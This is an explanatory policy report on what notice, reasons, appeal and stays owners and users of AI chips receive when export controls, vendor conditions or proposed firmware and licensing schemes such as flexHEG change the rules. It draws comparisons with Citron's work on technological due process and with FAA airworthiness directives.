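# Notice, appeal and due process for parties affected by changes to AI chip rules

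## How rules on deployed AI chips are changed, and whom a change affects

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors for training or running AI models. A chip rule is any condition on how or where an AI chip may run, whether the chip itself, a contract or a law enforces it. Governments make some chip rules and chip makers make others. A company that buys AI chips runs them in a data centre for years, and the rules can change in that time. The procedural question is what warning, explanation and chance to object the people under a rule should get when it changes.

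One such change took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppose a data-centre company in Norway bought American AI chips in 2025 and rents out computing time on them to anyone who pays. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now requires that company to get a US licence if it starts supplying large amounts of computing to a firm headquartered in China. If it was already doing so, it has 90 days to get the licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS issued this as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect immediately or soon after it is issued, with public comment afterwards.

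The Norwegian company's chips work as they did the day before the rule changed. The company could not shed the obligation by selling them. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advises clients that the control applies to anyone who holds the chips, including people who had no part in the original sale. BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, but the firm calls them contestable, so what an owner could lawfully do in 2025 is now in dispute too.

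### Four routes

The Norwegian example involves regulation, which changes what an owner may lawfully do without changing the hardware. This route is already in use, and the rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it while adding the new controls. More changes could come quickly, because the Secretary of Commerce only has to consult one other senior official before adding countries to the list of places where chip shipments need a licence.

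An owner who thinks a regulation is wrong or does not apply can at least keep the machines running while disputing it. This may be reckless, but some time passes between the alleged breach and the penalty, and most legal procedure happens during that time.

Chip owners comply with a vendor's conditions because they need to stay on good terms with their supplier. On 30 November 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It dates from 2025 and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), which predicts consequences for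 Nvidia's partners with operations in Malaysia and Singapore. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

This route also exists, but its reach is uneven because chip designers often do not sell to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. A vendor may therefore have no contract with the chip's owner, in which case it has to attach its condition to something the owner will want later, such as partner status or the next order.

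The other two routes act through the chip itself, and using them to enforce chip rules is still only a proposal. The first is a signed update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. The signature is cryptographic proof of who issued the update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor's firmware could hold a set of rules, for example that the chip will not run unless it can prove that it is near a trusted landmark. Whoever controls the updates would control these rules, and in the proposal that could be anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states. The chip would accept an update only if enough of the named parties had signed it.

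The owner could not simply decline an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor should block the chip unless it installs new firmware regularly, say every three months, and the interval would be adjustable.

An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip would stop working or, in the narrower version that Petrie and colleagues describe, would stop running computations above a certain size. (An export licence, by contrast, is government permission to ship controlled goods or transfer them abroad.) An operating licence can lapse because of a policy decision, a billing dispute or a server outage. The chips would then be disabled or limited without anyone having ordered it, and the owner might have no document to appeal against.

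Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they list unsolved technical problems. A narrower mandate, the Chip Security Act, is closer to becoming law. This bill before the US Congress would require location verification for AI chips. Tavenner still described it as a proposal at the end of October 2026.

A change can also come through more than one route. Nvidia has announced that it is implementing the BIS remote-access rules worldwide. A cloud customer who loses access to computing may then be unable to tell whether the law required it or the vendor was being cautious, and so may not know whom to complain to.

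### Who can lose what

The chip maker can lose sales, including to competitors if buyers come to expect new restrictions after purchase. Unlike most affected parties, it often also writes or carries out the rule.

The chip owner, often a cloud provider, has the most money directly at stake. It can lose customers, and under the November rule it can lose access to future chips. Under a firmware or licence scheme, it could lose the use of machines it has already paid for. BIS also expects data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

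A cloud customer, which rents computing time on chips that someone else owns, can lose access halfway through training a model even if it did nothing to prompt this. Whether the November rule applies to a customer depends on where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, so the rule can cover a Singaporean subsidiary with an ordinary business because its parent is in Shanghai.

A rule change can also affect the cloud customer's own users. A clinic may use a transcription service that runs on rented chips, and may learn of a chip rule only when the service stops. The clinic has no contract with the chip owner and has never heard of the chip maker, and BIS would not think to notify it.

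Foreign governments can lose control over what happens in data centres in their countries. BIS listed Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher risk of diversion. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system.

### The procedural terms

| Term | Meaning | Invented chip example |
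|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning to those affected before a change takes effect, with enough detail to respond | A chip maker tells owners in March that June's firmware will block chips outside 40 listed countries |
| Statement of reasons | The decision-maker's explanation of the facts and grounds for a change | A regulator tells a data centre which customer it believes to be Chinese-owned, and why |
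| Appeal | A request that someone with power to reverse a decision look at it again | An owner disputes a finding that 500 of its chips have left Malaysia |
| Stay | A suspension of a decision during a challenge to it | The 500 chips keep running until the appeal ends |
| General rule | A rule that binds a whole class | Every data centre above a certain size must report where its chips are |
| Individual order | A decision aimed at named parties | One cloud company must stop serving one customer |

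For chip owners, the stay may matter more than anything else in the table. Owners can't rent out lost computing time later, and their hardware ages whether or not it runs, so they gain little from winning an appeal after a year with the machines off.

How much process people get depends on the last two rows. The difference in American law goes back to two Supreme Court cases about taxes. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had imposed a special tax on certain property owners because of their particular circumstances, and the Court held that due process protected them. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the tax fell on everyone, and the Court found no right to a hearing because giving every affected person a direct voice would be impracticable. Congress later gave the public a chance to comment on general rules as a partial substitute for a hearing, chiefly through the Administrative Procedure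 Act.

A chip rule can be general in its wording but affect only one company in practice. For example, a firmware update might apply to all clusters of a certain size in a region where only one company has such a cluster, and stop that company's machines.

### Citron on policy made in code

Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that software inside government had already broken down the line between making rules and deciding individual cases. Her main example is Colorado's computer system for public benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

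Her argument is roughly that turning a legal rule into code requires interpretation, and that programmers often simplify or misread the rule. The code then decides every case, so the misreading has the effect of a new general rule. An agency that wants a new general rule normally has to publish it, take comments and explain itself. None of this happened here, and because the code was closed, the public could not even find out that the rule had changed.

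Citron argues that a bug can amount to a new policy even though it is a mistake, because courts look at what an agency does. She cites a federal appeals court that found a new rule where an agency had followed a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. Her legal conclusion is arguable, and she presents it as an argument rather than settled law. Whether the programmer intended the change makes very little difference to a patient who is refused treatment because of it.

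She adds a second problem, which is that someone the system treats wrongly may be unable to tell which remedy they need. For example, a woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street, but the system does not treat her as homeless. A caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, which calls for an individual hearing, or the code may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives, which calls for public rulemaking.

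Citron was writing about government software, so applying the argument to AI chips is an inference, though it seems a fair one on the main point. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, and lawyers can argue about what that phrase covers. If a government wanted firmware to apply the exemption, an engineer would have to pick a measurable feature that separates a recommender system from a chatbot, and that choice would determine what the exemption meant on every chip that received the update. The location of a customer's parent company would be even harder to check, because it can't be detected from the computation. The engineer would need a list of forbidden customers, and whoever kept that list would be making policy.

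Chip owners would also face the homeless woman's difficulty. If their chips stop, the cause might be a faulty location reading or a badly written rule, and they would have no way of knowing which.

Chip owners would find it harder to work around a bad rule than the caseworkers in Colorado did. While Colorado's programmers were slow to fix the bad rules, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around them. This was a terrible way to run a benefits office, but it let the people closest to the error limit some of the damage. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose is meant to prevent workarounds, and it would also prevent justified ones. People affected by a chip rule also have weaker legal protection, because the duties Citron relies on bind public agencies. A private chip maker that changes a rule on its own initiative owes the owner whatever the contract provides, and may owe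 the owner's customers nothing.

The comparison is somewhat weaker for large cloud providers, which have lawyers, can negotiate before they buy, and stand to lose mostly money. That objection has very little force for the clinic with the transcription service. Petrie and colleagues also want their design to be fully open source and auditable, which would answer much of Citron's complaint about secrecy. Open code lets an owner read the rule, but it does not provide time to respond or anyone to respond to.

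Some of Citron's remedies would transfer easily to chip rules. She wants independent policy experts to write test cases with known correct answers, and agencies to run them before launch and whenever policy changes. A chip maker could test a proposed update the same way before signing it. She also wants boards where affected people can comment on a system's design, and suggests that agencies consider not automating policies that have never gone through public rulemaking.

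Citron's point about cost may be her most useful one for chips. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, and they tend to do this one case at a time. Citron argues that the cost of an expert review of code should instead be compared with the expected losses it would prevent for all users, because a software correction costs almost nothing to repeat. A $200,000 review is hard to justify if it spares one owner a $5,000 loss, but if the same faulty update would cause that loss at each of 1,000 data centres, the review would prevent $5 million in losses.

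### Seven questions to ask of any change

The agency named on a rule may not have written it. In its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The first two questions are therefore separate. All seven questions apply equally to a regulator, a chip maker and the bodies that govern older technologies, such as aviation authorities and browser companies.

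1. Who proposes the change?
2. Who approves it, and can they refuse?
3. How much notice do those affected get? BIS released the November rule four days before it took effect.
4. What reasons does the decision-maker give, and are they specific enough to dispute?
5. What appeal is there, and does it go to anyone other than the original decision-maker?
6. Is a stay available, or does the change bite while the appeal is pending?
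7. Who is left out, in the sense of having something to lose but no right to notice, reasons or appeal?

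## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: updates that need several signatures

Petrie and colleagues call their design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Its sealed enclosure contains a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that enforces the rules in its current firmware.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out the main idea before the 2025 reports. A multilateral process would decide the rules, and chips would receive them in regular broadcasts carrying several signatures. The memo said convincing prototypes could be demonstrated by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEG among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The procedure for changing the rules is therefore still open to argument.

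### How the chip checks an update

Devices with signed firmware usually trust one party, the manufacturer. The manufacturer signs each new version with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) keeps this technique but lets the device require signatures from at least k of n named parties. Its pseudocode takes as input the new firmware, a list of signatures, each with its signer's name, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and k. The guarantee processor then works through these steps.

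1. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone altered a single character of the file.
2. It takes the first signature on the list and ignores it if the signer is not in the table.
3. It also ignores the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer, so nobody can vote twice.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If they match, it adds the signer to the set of valid signers.
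5. As soon as the set holds k signers, it accepts the update. Otherwise it moves on to the next signature, and if the list runs out first, it rejects the update.

Suppose seven governments hold keys and an update needs signatures from five of them, so n = 7 and k = 5. The chip accepts a file with valid signatures from five different governments. If two of the five signatures come from the same government, the chip counts only four signers and rejects the file.

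None of the steps sets a waiting period, requires reasons or involves the chip's owner. The chip would accept a file as soon as it had five signatures, whether the five governments had spent a year consulting or had signed without reading it. The pseudocode is only a sketch, and Petrie and Aarne say the real logic could be more complex, but anyone who wants a fair procedure would have to add one.

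The algorithm also doesn't specify who writes the update. Chip designs are generally proprietary, and Petrie and Aarne expect that changing the firmware on existing chips would require substantial help from their designers. A government with a key can refuse to sign an update, but it may find it much harder to write its own.

### Three refusals out of seven

With seven signers and a threshold of five, three refusals block a change. Two are not enough, because the other five can still sign. In general it takes n − k + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

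Aarne and Petrie focus on a stricter arrangement in which every member of a small set of "approvers" must sign, so each has a veto. They think powerful states would insist on this anyway. Under a voting system, the others could join together against one state, for example by writing rules that slow down a type of chip or AI model that it mostly uses. But requiring unanimity means that new restrictions take effect only when the government least worried about AI agrees to them.

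Requiring every signatory to approve an update makes it harder to impose new restrictions on chip owners, but it also makes it harder to free them from a bad rule already in force, because repealing the rule takes another update with the same number of signatures.

Different kinds of update could require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number in a settings file, within a fixed range, might need only a smaller majority. A number is easier to check than new code, but a small change to the file can still have a large effect on a chip owner. Suppose the setting is the largest computation that chips will run without a special permit, and the permitted range is 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Four out of seven governments could then lower the limit from 10^27 to 10^24, and a company halfway through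 a computation of 10^26 operations would have to stop.

An update can also change who approves later updates. Five of the seven governments could sign a version that removes the other two from the table of approvers and lowers the threshold from five to three, so that three governments could approve later updates. David Dalrymple, who came up with the original flexHEG idea, regards this flexibility as a strength. His talk *flexHEG* (2025) argues that a scheme could start with one country or a few and become more multilateral later, without new hardware. The same mechanism could also make a scheme less multilateral. An obvious repair is to require more signatures for changes to the table than for any other change, perhaps all seven, which Petrie and Aarne's variable thresholds would allow.

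Dalrymple's original plan had a stronger safeguard, which let updates permanently rule out certain kinds of later update. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably could not do this. Engineers would need a formal language precise enough to define something like "adding a backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit what they could change later.

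### How much warning a licence leaves

Signatures determine which updates a chip may accept but do not make an owner install them. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose that each operating licence specify a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor blocks the chip if it has run too long without a licence or if its firmware is older than that minimum.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such a licence could contain the chip's identity, an expiry date and a signature from a regulator or treaty partner. It could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The expiry date matters because an owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a message telling it to stop, whereas expiry works even if the owner does not cooperate.

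How much warning owners get would depend on when their chips' licences expire. Suppose licences last 90 days, and a data centre with 9,000 chips renews them evenly, 100 a day. On 1 March the issuer publishes version 12 and makes it the minimum for every licence issued from that day. The 100 chips whose licences expire that day need version 12 at once, while the 100 that renewed the day before can stay on version 11 for another 89 days. On average, chips have 45 days left, and a third have 30 days or less.

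Even 45 days may overstate the notice an owner gets. A large training run spreads one computation over thousands of chips, and an owner who can't split it between old and new rules would have to move every chip to the new rules when the first licence expired. The issuer could easily fix this by publishing version 12 a month before any licence required it. Every chip would then have at least 30 days' notice, and the average would rise to 75 days.

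The lag gives owners their only notice, but Petrie and Aarne treat it as a weakness and would like to reduce it. They point out that owners with three-month licences could ignore an update for three months. This is a reason to make licences shorter, although very frequent renewals would burden operators.

Other designs leave less time. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licences that last for days, chiefly so that a broken network connection does not stop the chips. If owners renewed licences daily, the average warning would be 12 hours. A licence tops up an allowance that falls with each operation, so a busy chip runs out sooner than an idle one. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an owner who restarts a machine for maintenance would need a new licence immediately. If that licence specified a new minimum version, the owner would get no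 warning.

### Who can switch the chips off

Suppose that rule updates need five signatures out of seven, but a single national regulator issues the operating licences. The regulator can't change any rule, but it can stop renewing licences. Half the chips in the 90-day example would then be idle after 45 days, and all of them after 90. The regulator could get the same result by issuing licences that require version 99 when the newest signed version is 12, because nobody could comply. The five-signature requirement gives an owner very little protection if one office can do this.

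*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents a "pause button" as the purpose of licensing. Governments or international bodies could use it to halt large AI computations on chips already in use, for instance if a chip had moved to a prohibited country or export controls had changed.

Petrie and colleagues mention several ways to share the power to license chips. One is to require all or a majority of a group of governments to sign each licence, which they say would ensure international accountability. But this puts chip owners at risk, because a chip stops working if its licence lacks enough signatures, whereas a rule update that lacks enough signatures just leaves the old rule in place. The more signatures a licence needs, the fewer governments have to refuse to sign to shut a chip down.

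| Signatures a licence needs, out of 7 | Refusals that shut a chip down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie recommend the arrangement in the top row to protect against abuse. If a licence from any one major state is enough, all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips shut down. A licence should need three signatures if a shutdown is to require the agreement of five governments, as a rule change does in the example.

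But a low threshold makes the rules easier to evade. If one signature is enough, a friendly government can keep licensing its own companies' chips under an old minimum version. Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar case, in which every approver agrees to a stricter update but one secretly extends the life of the old rules in some of its data centres. They suggest partial remedies, such as signing devices that number everything they sign in sequence, so that a government could not issue two conflicting approvals, and leave the details to further research. Governments would probably not accept a threshold as low as one, while a threshold of five would let any three signatories block approvals that owners need.

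A signature can also be missing without a deliberate refusal. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories as an open problem in a similar scheme for approving individual training runs. A chip can't distinguish a government that has refused to sign from one whose signing office is closed. Petrie describes the extreme case, in which an attacker destroys every copy of the licensing keys and the chips stop permanently. The proposed defence is to keep encrypted backups in several places.

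A government might also withhold a licence for reasons unrelated to the owner. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto, under which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. They don't expect states to use it regularly, but it would give states that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology. A cloud provider that had followed every rule could still lose the use of its machines because of a negotiation between states.

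Petrie and colleagues distinguish between rulesets, which are generally the same for everyone, and discretionary mechanisms such as licences, which can single out a company for conduct that the chip cannot observe. This is close to the legal distinction between general rules and individual orders, but the flexHEG designs give the general rules more procedure. They include a detailed process for approving updates and much less on what happens to an owner whose licence does not arrive. Ansari similarly complains that shared authority to disable chips has been proposed "conceptually but not designed in detail".

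Licensing by a single issuer, the less protected part of the scheme, could also arrive first. Petrie and Aarne, like *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say a firmware update might make it possible on current chips. The full flexHEG design would take much longer to build.

### The baseline ruleset

Owners would have less to fear from a lapsed licence if their chips kept some abilities regardless of what the signers did. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. When a licence or set of rules expired, the chip would fall back on the baseline instead of stopping.

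The baseline might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, as long as the chip could confirm the cluster's size and its limited connection to the outside. It might also allow workloads that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as running a named AI model with its safeguards in place. A clinic's transcription service could then keep running after its licence lapsed, if the authorities had approved the model it uses, but a company training a large new model would still have to stop.

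The baseline protects owners only if nobody can take it away, but that permanence creates what Petrie and Aarne call a major downside. If someone finds a security flaw in the baseline, the signers can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it. Users exploiting the flaw would have the strongest reason to refuse. For example, a bug might let 10,000 networked chips pass as 100 separate small clusters. Anyone who wanted to escape the rules could then let their licences lapse and run on the faulty baseline permanently.

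The level of the baseline is also hard to choose, because a high one weakens the whole scheme and a low one protects hardly anybody. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to include in early versions of the technology and suggest that engineers could perhaps add it later. In that case, the first owners under the scheme would have the least protection.

A simpler protection is to let the owner decide whether to install an update. The chip would prove to a regulator which version of the rules it was running. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's original plan. A regulator who disliked the owner's choice would have to pursue the owner by ordinary means, and the machines would keep running in the meantime. But a determined rule-breaker could also keep its machines running, so governments worried about catastrophe may not accept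 this approach.

### Building in notice and reasons

A fixed delay needs a reliable clock, which the flexHEG design already includes. The firmware could refuse to apply an update until, say, 30 days after its publication. Proving the publication date is harder, because the signers could backdate a file. Petrie and Aarne describe a technique for another purpose that would also work here. A chip can check that a file's hash has been in a public record, such as a blockchain, for a given time.

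Signers could remove the delay only through an update that would itself have to wait 30 days. The delay would also need to cover licences, because a month's notice of new rules doesn't help an owner whose licence expires tomorrow and whose issuer has decided, without telling them, not to renew it.

Phala, which supplies software for running programs in protected hardware, documents a scheme of this kind in its *On-chain Governance Model*. A service releases cryptographic keys only to programs on an approved list, so removing a program from the list cuts off its access to keys. The scheme records every change on a public blockchain. For production use, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by at least two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. With seven signers, at least five must approve, as in the flexHEG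 example.

Nobody can skip Phala's delay, even to cut off a program known to be compromised. This is a serious drawback, and the documentation tells users to plan for it. Three days would be enough for people to notice a hostile change, warn their customers and perhaps move urgent work elsewhere. They could hardly prepare an appeal in that time, and the documented workflow has no step for an objector to stop the change. Both the delay and the multiple signers are optional. Without them, an administrator's edits to the list take effect immediately.

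A long delay would conflict with Dalrymple's proposal, because he wants governments to be able to update the rules perhaps every 10 minutes in case of an AI catastrophe. His worry is reasonable, since a month is a long time if someone has just discovered that a common training method produces dangerous systems. One compromise would be to let six of the seven signers pass a rule without the delay, but have it lapse after two weeks unless the signers confirm it through the slower process.

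A public log of updates would be fairly easy to add. The chip could reject any update whose hash was missing from the log, which would prevent secret versions aimed at particular owners. As Petrie and Aarne note, a signature is itself proof that a government signed something. Proving that it did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds its private key. This is a problem for licences, because a chip shuts down when nobody signs, and the log would then have no entry for the owner to challenge. The issuer would also need a duty to sign and publish its refusals.

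The firmware file could include the reasons for an update, so that the signatures covered them too, and the chip could reject a file that had none. But the chip could not check whether the reasons were adequate, so someone outside would have to read them. Someone would also have to assess an owner's proposal to meet the purpose of a rule in a different way. Aviation regulators can approve such alternatives, but a chip that compares version numbers can only register that the firmware is out of date.

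### Suspending a rule that chips have already installed

A stay is the hardest protection to provide. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that flexHEG chips would refuse to return to an earlier version of the rules. Otherwise an owner could install the new version, prove to an inspector that they had done so, and then go back to the old one.

Suppose version 12 bans a kind of computation that version 11 allowed, and a court suspends the ban while it hears a challenge. For chips still running version 11, the licence issuer only has to keep issuing licences that accept version 11. Owners who complied most promptly would be the hardest to help, because chips that have installed version 12 can't go back. For those chips, somebody has to write version 13, containing the old rules, and persuade five of the seven governments to sign it. If three refused, the ban would remain in force on those chips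 despite the court's order.

A court in one country may be unable to compel those signatures. It could perhaps order its own government to sign, but it would have no obvious authority over the other six, at least four of which would also have to agree. In 2024 a customer of DigiCert, which issues the certificates that identify websites, got a court order to stop DigiCert from withdrawing the customer's certificates, but that court had to restrain only one company.

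The closest thing to a stay in the published design is a way to extend existing rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, if the governments can't agree on a replacement for firmware that is about to expire, a majority of them, or possibly just one, can extend the current version. This is meant to stop a single government from coercing the others by refusing to sign.

An agreement could give a tribunal a similar but narrower power through a key that can only suspend a disputed rule for 60 days. For this to work on chips that had already updated, version 12 would have to include version 11's rules as well as its own. A corrupt or captured tribunal could use the key to favour particular data centres, so its orders should go into the public log.

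If the enclosure detects an attempt to break in, it may permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, but neither a stay nor a successful appeal could restore a chip disabled by mistake. The owner's only useful remedy would be compensation.

### Owners and customers hold no signature

Dalrymple's talk has the most explicit account of what a chip should guarantee to its owner. Whatever later updates contain, the chip must never help anyone covertly read or alter the owner's data. The governing authority controls what engineers call availability, which is whether the chip will run a given computation at all. However, the hardware must restrict availability only under "transparently disclosed policies", with no secret way to shut down somebody's operations.

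If enforced, this condition would rule out unexplained licence refusals, which is a substantial protection. It does not amount to notice, because a policy could take effect ten minutes after publication and still satisfy it. It also gives the owner no one to appeal to. Dalrymple allows policies to include some confidential data, so an owner might not see everything that led to a refusal.

Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, major states or groups of states would approve updates, and their public keys would be built into the guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states might share a key as a bloc. Under a voting system, some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote, but chip owners in general and cloud customers would not get one. A data-centre company in Norway would have a say only if Norway belonged to a bloc with a key, and then only as far as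 it could influence that bloc.

Owners could have notice, reasons and an appeal without holding a key, so the argument against giving them a veto does not rule out these protections. That argument is a good one, because the rules exist to constrain owners, and letting a company veto its own regulation would defeat that purpose. Aarne and Petrie add that governments would be unlikely to build anything like this unless they believed AI to be about as dangerous as nuclear technology. They also suggest that states write safeguards against abuse into national laws or even constitutions.

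Petrie and colleagues describe one arrangement that starts with the owner's consent. In a binding commitment, an owner places its chips under a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. Others can verify the commitment. The owner knows the rules and the end date in advance, which no other version of the scheme guarantees.

A flexHEG chip could also help cloud customers by proving which version of the rules it was running. A company about to rent 5,000 chips for three months could ask for that proof before signing, and could ask the provider when the licences expire. If the rules changed in the second month, the customer would depend on its contract with the provider, and the provider might have had no warning either.

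## Airworthiness directives: ordered changes to machines already in service

Aviation regulators already have a power much like the one the flexHEG designs would give to a group of signers. They can order a company to change the hardware or software in an aircraft it bought years ago, and forbid it to fly the aircraft until it does. These orders are called airworthiness directives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them for aircraft registered in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in Europe.

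An airworthiness directive legally binds the aircraft's owner but does not physically prevent the aircraft from flying. An airliner with an overdue repair can still take off, though the airline would be breaking the law.

### A transponder replacement on the Boeing 787

A transponder is the radio that answers signals from air traffic control and other aircraft. The transponders on some Boeing 787s stopped working when the planes flew through a particular kind of radio interference. Boeing wrote instructions for replacing two processor units, and the FAA then required the replacement.

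| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Boeing issues a bulletin with the instructions |
| 13 June 2025 | The FAA publishes a proposed rule and asks for comments |
| 28 July 2025 | The comment period ends after 45 days |
| 12 March 2026 | The FAA publishes the final rule |
| 16 April 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| April 2030 | The 48 months for replacing the units run out |

The FAA's proposed rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), described the fault precisely enough for an engineer to dispute it. The transponder should have answered at least 90% of signals correctly during the interference but did not. A crew could lose the transponder and its collision warnings without knowing, and then hit another aircraft. The FAA also itemised the cost. Four hours of labour at $85 an hour and $52,661 in parts came to $53,001 per aircraft, or $7,950,150 for the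 150 aircraft on the US register.

Several airlines objected. Kenya Airways wanted the FAA to wait because Boeing and the parts supplier, Collins Aerospace, had not yet found the root cause. KLM and United said they could not get the parts. An anonymous commenter wanted the deadline cut from 48 months to 12, arguing that new 5G phone networks would make the interference worse. The FAA answered each of them in writing in the final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), but made no substantive changes.

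Some of the FAA's answers to comments were useful because an airline can plan around them and hold the agency to them later. The FAA told one commenter that the units do not use the same frequencies as 5G. It also reported that Collins had confirmed it would increase supply, and said it would consider extensions for airlines that could show an acceptable level of safety. American Airlines asked whether it could install later approved versions of the related software without special permission, and the FAA confirmed that it could.

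The FAA had also given owners more time. Boeing's timetable ran from the date of its bulletin, but the FAA's ran from the date its own rule took effect, 14 months later.

Replacement parts can cost much more than this. Another 787 directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), published in June, requires a new cockpit control panel because the old one can change the selected altitude by itself. The replacement costs up to $405,170 per aircraft, or about $66 million for 163 aircraft. Honeywell, which makes the panel, has said its warranty may cover some or all of this, but the operator is legally required to comply either way.

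The FAA found that one of the owners was a small business with a single aircraft, for which the maximum cost was 21.1% of annual revenue. It still certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, a test that depends on how many firms are affected. A rule can look affordable for owners as a group and still be very hard on one of them, which is a reason to let individual owners ask for different treatment.

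### The statute behind the timetable

The FAA followed these steps because of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency to publish a proposed rule or a description of the issues and to let interested people comment in writing. The agency must consider the comments and explain the final rule's "basis and purpose". It must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, and the transponder rule allowed 35 days. Interested people can also petition the agency later to amend or repeal a rule.

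The right to comment does not depend on nationality or on owning the machine. Kenya Airways, KLM and a pilots' union all commented. The FAA had to consider their comments but did not have to agree with them.

An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must put the finding and brief reasons in the rule. It can also shorten the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect for good cause. Air safety is one of the oldest examples. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, quote a 1947 Justice Department manual that describes an accident investigation showing that a safety rule must change without delay.

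Courts decide whether good cause existed, and they read the exception narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), a threat to public safety can justify skipping notice and comment, but only if the agency has documented the threat in its record. Agencies still use the exception often. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025.

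An agency that invokes good cause often takes comments after the rule is in force, which helps the people affected less than earlier consultation would. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis of interim final rules which found that 69% of those issued under President Obama and 82% of those from the first Trump administration had no later final version. If the agency does take later comments and issues a new final rule, a court may treat the original failure to consult as harmless.

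The exception for "a military or foreign affairs function" is broader in effect. It exempts a rule from section 553 entirely, so that section does not require the agency to take comments, explain the rule or wait 30 days before it takes effect. In February 2025, the US Secretary of State determined that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign-affairs function (Rubio, 2025). Read literally, this would cover chip exports and quite possibly computing sold to customers abroad.

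Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, predicted that courts would probably reject the determination. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a 2026 case that lends this prediction some support. A federal court in Washington refused to apply the foreign affairs exception to a rule on immigration appeals, because the government's theory would have covered nearly any immigration rule. The government has appealed. The dispute may matter less for chips than it seems, since Congress has separately exempted most export-control work from the APA.

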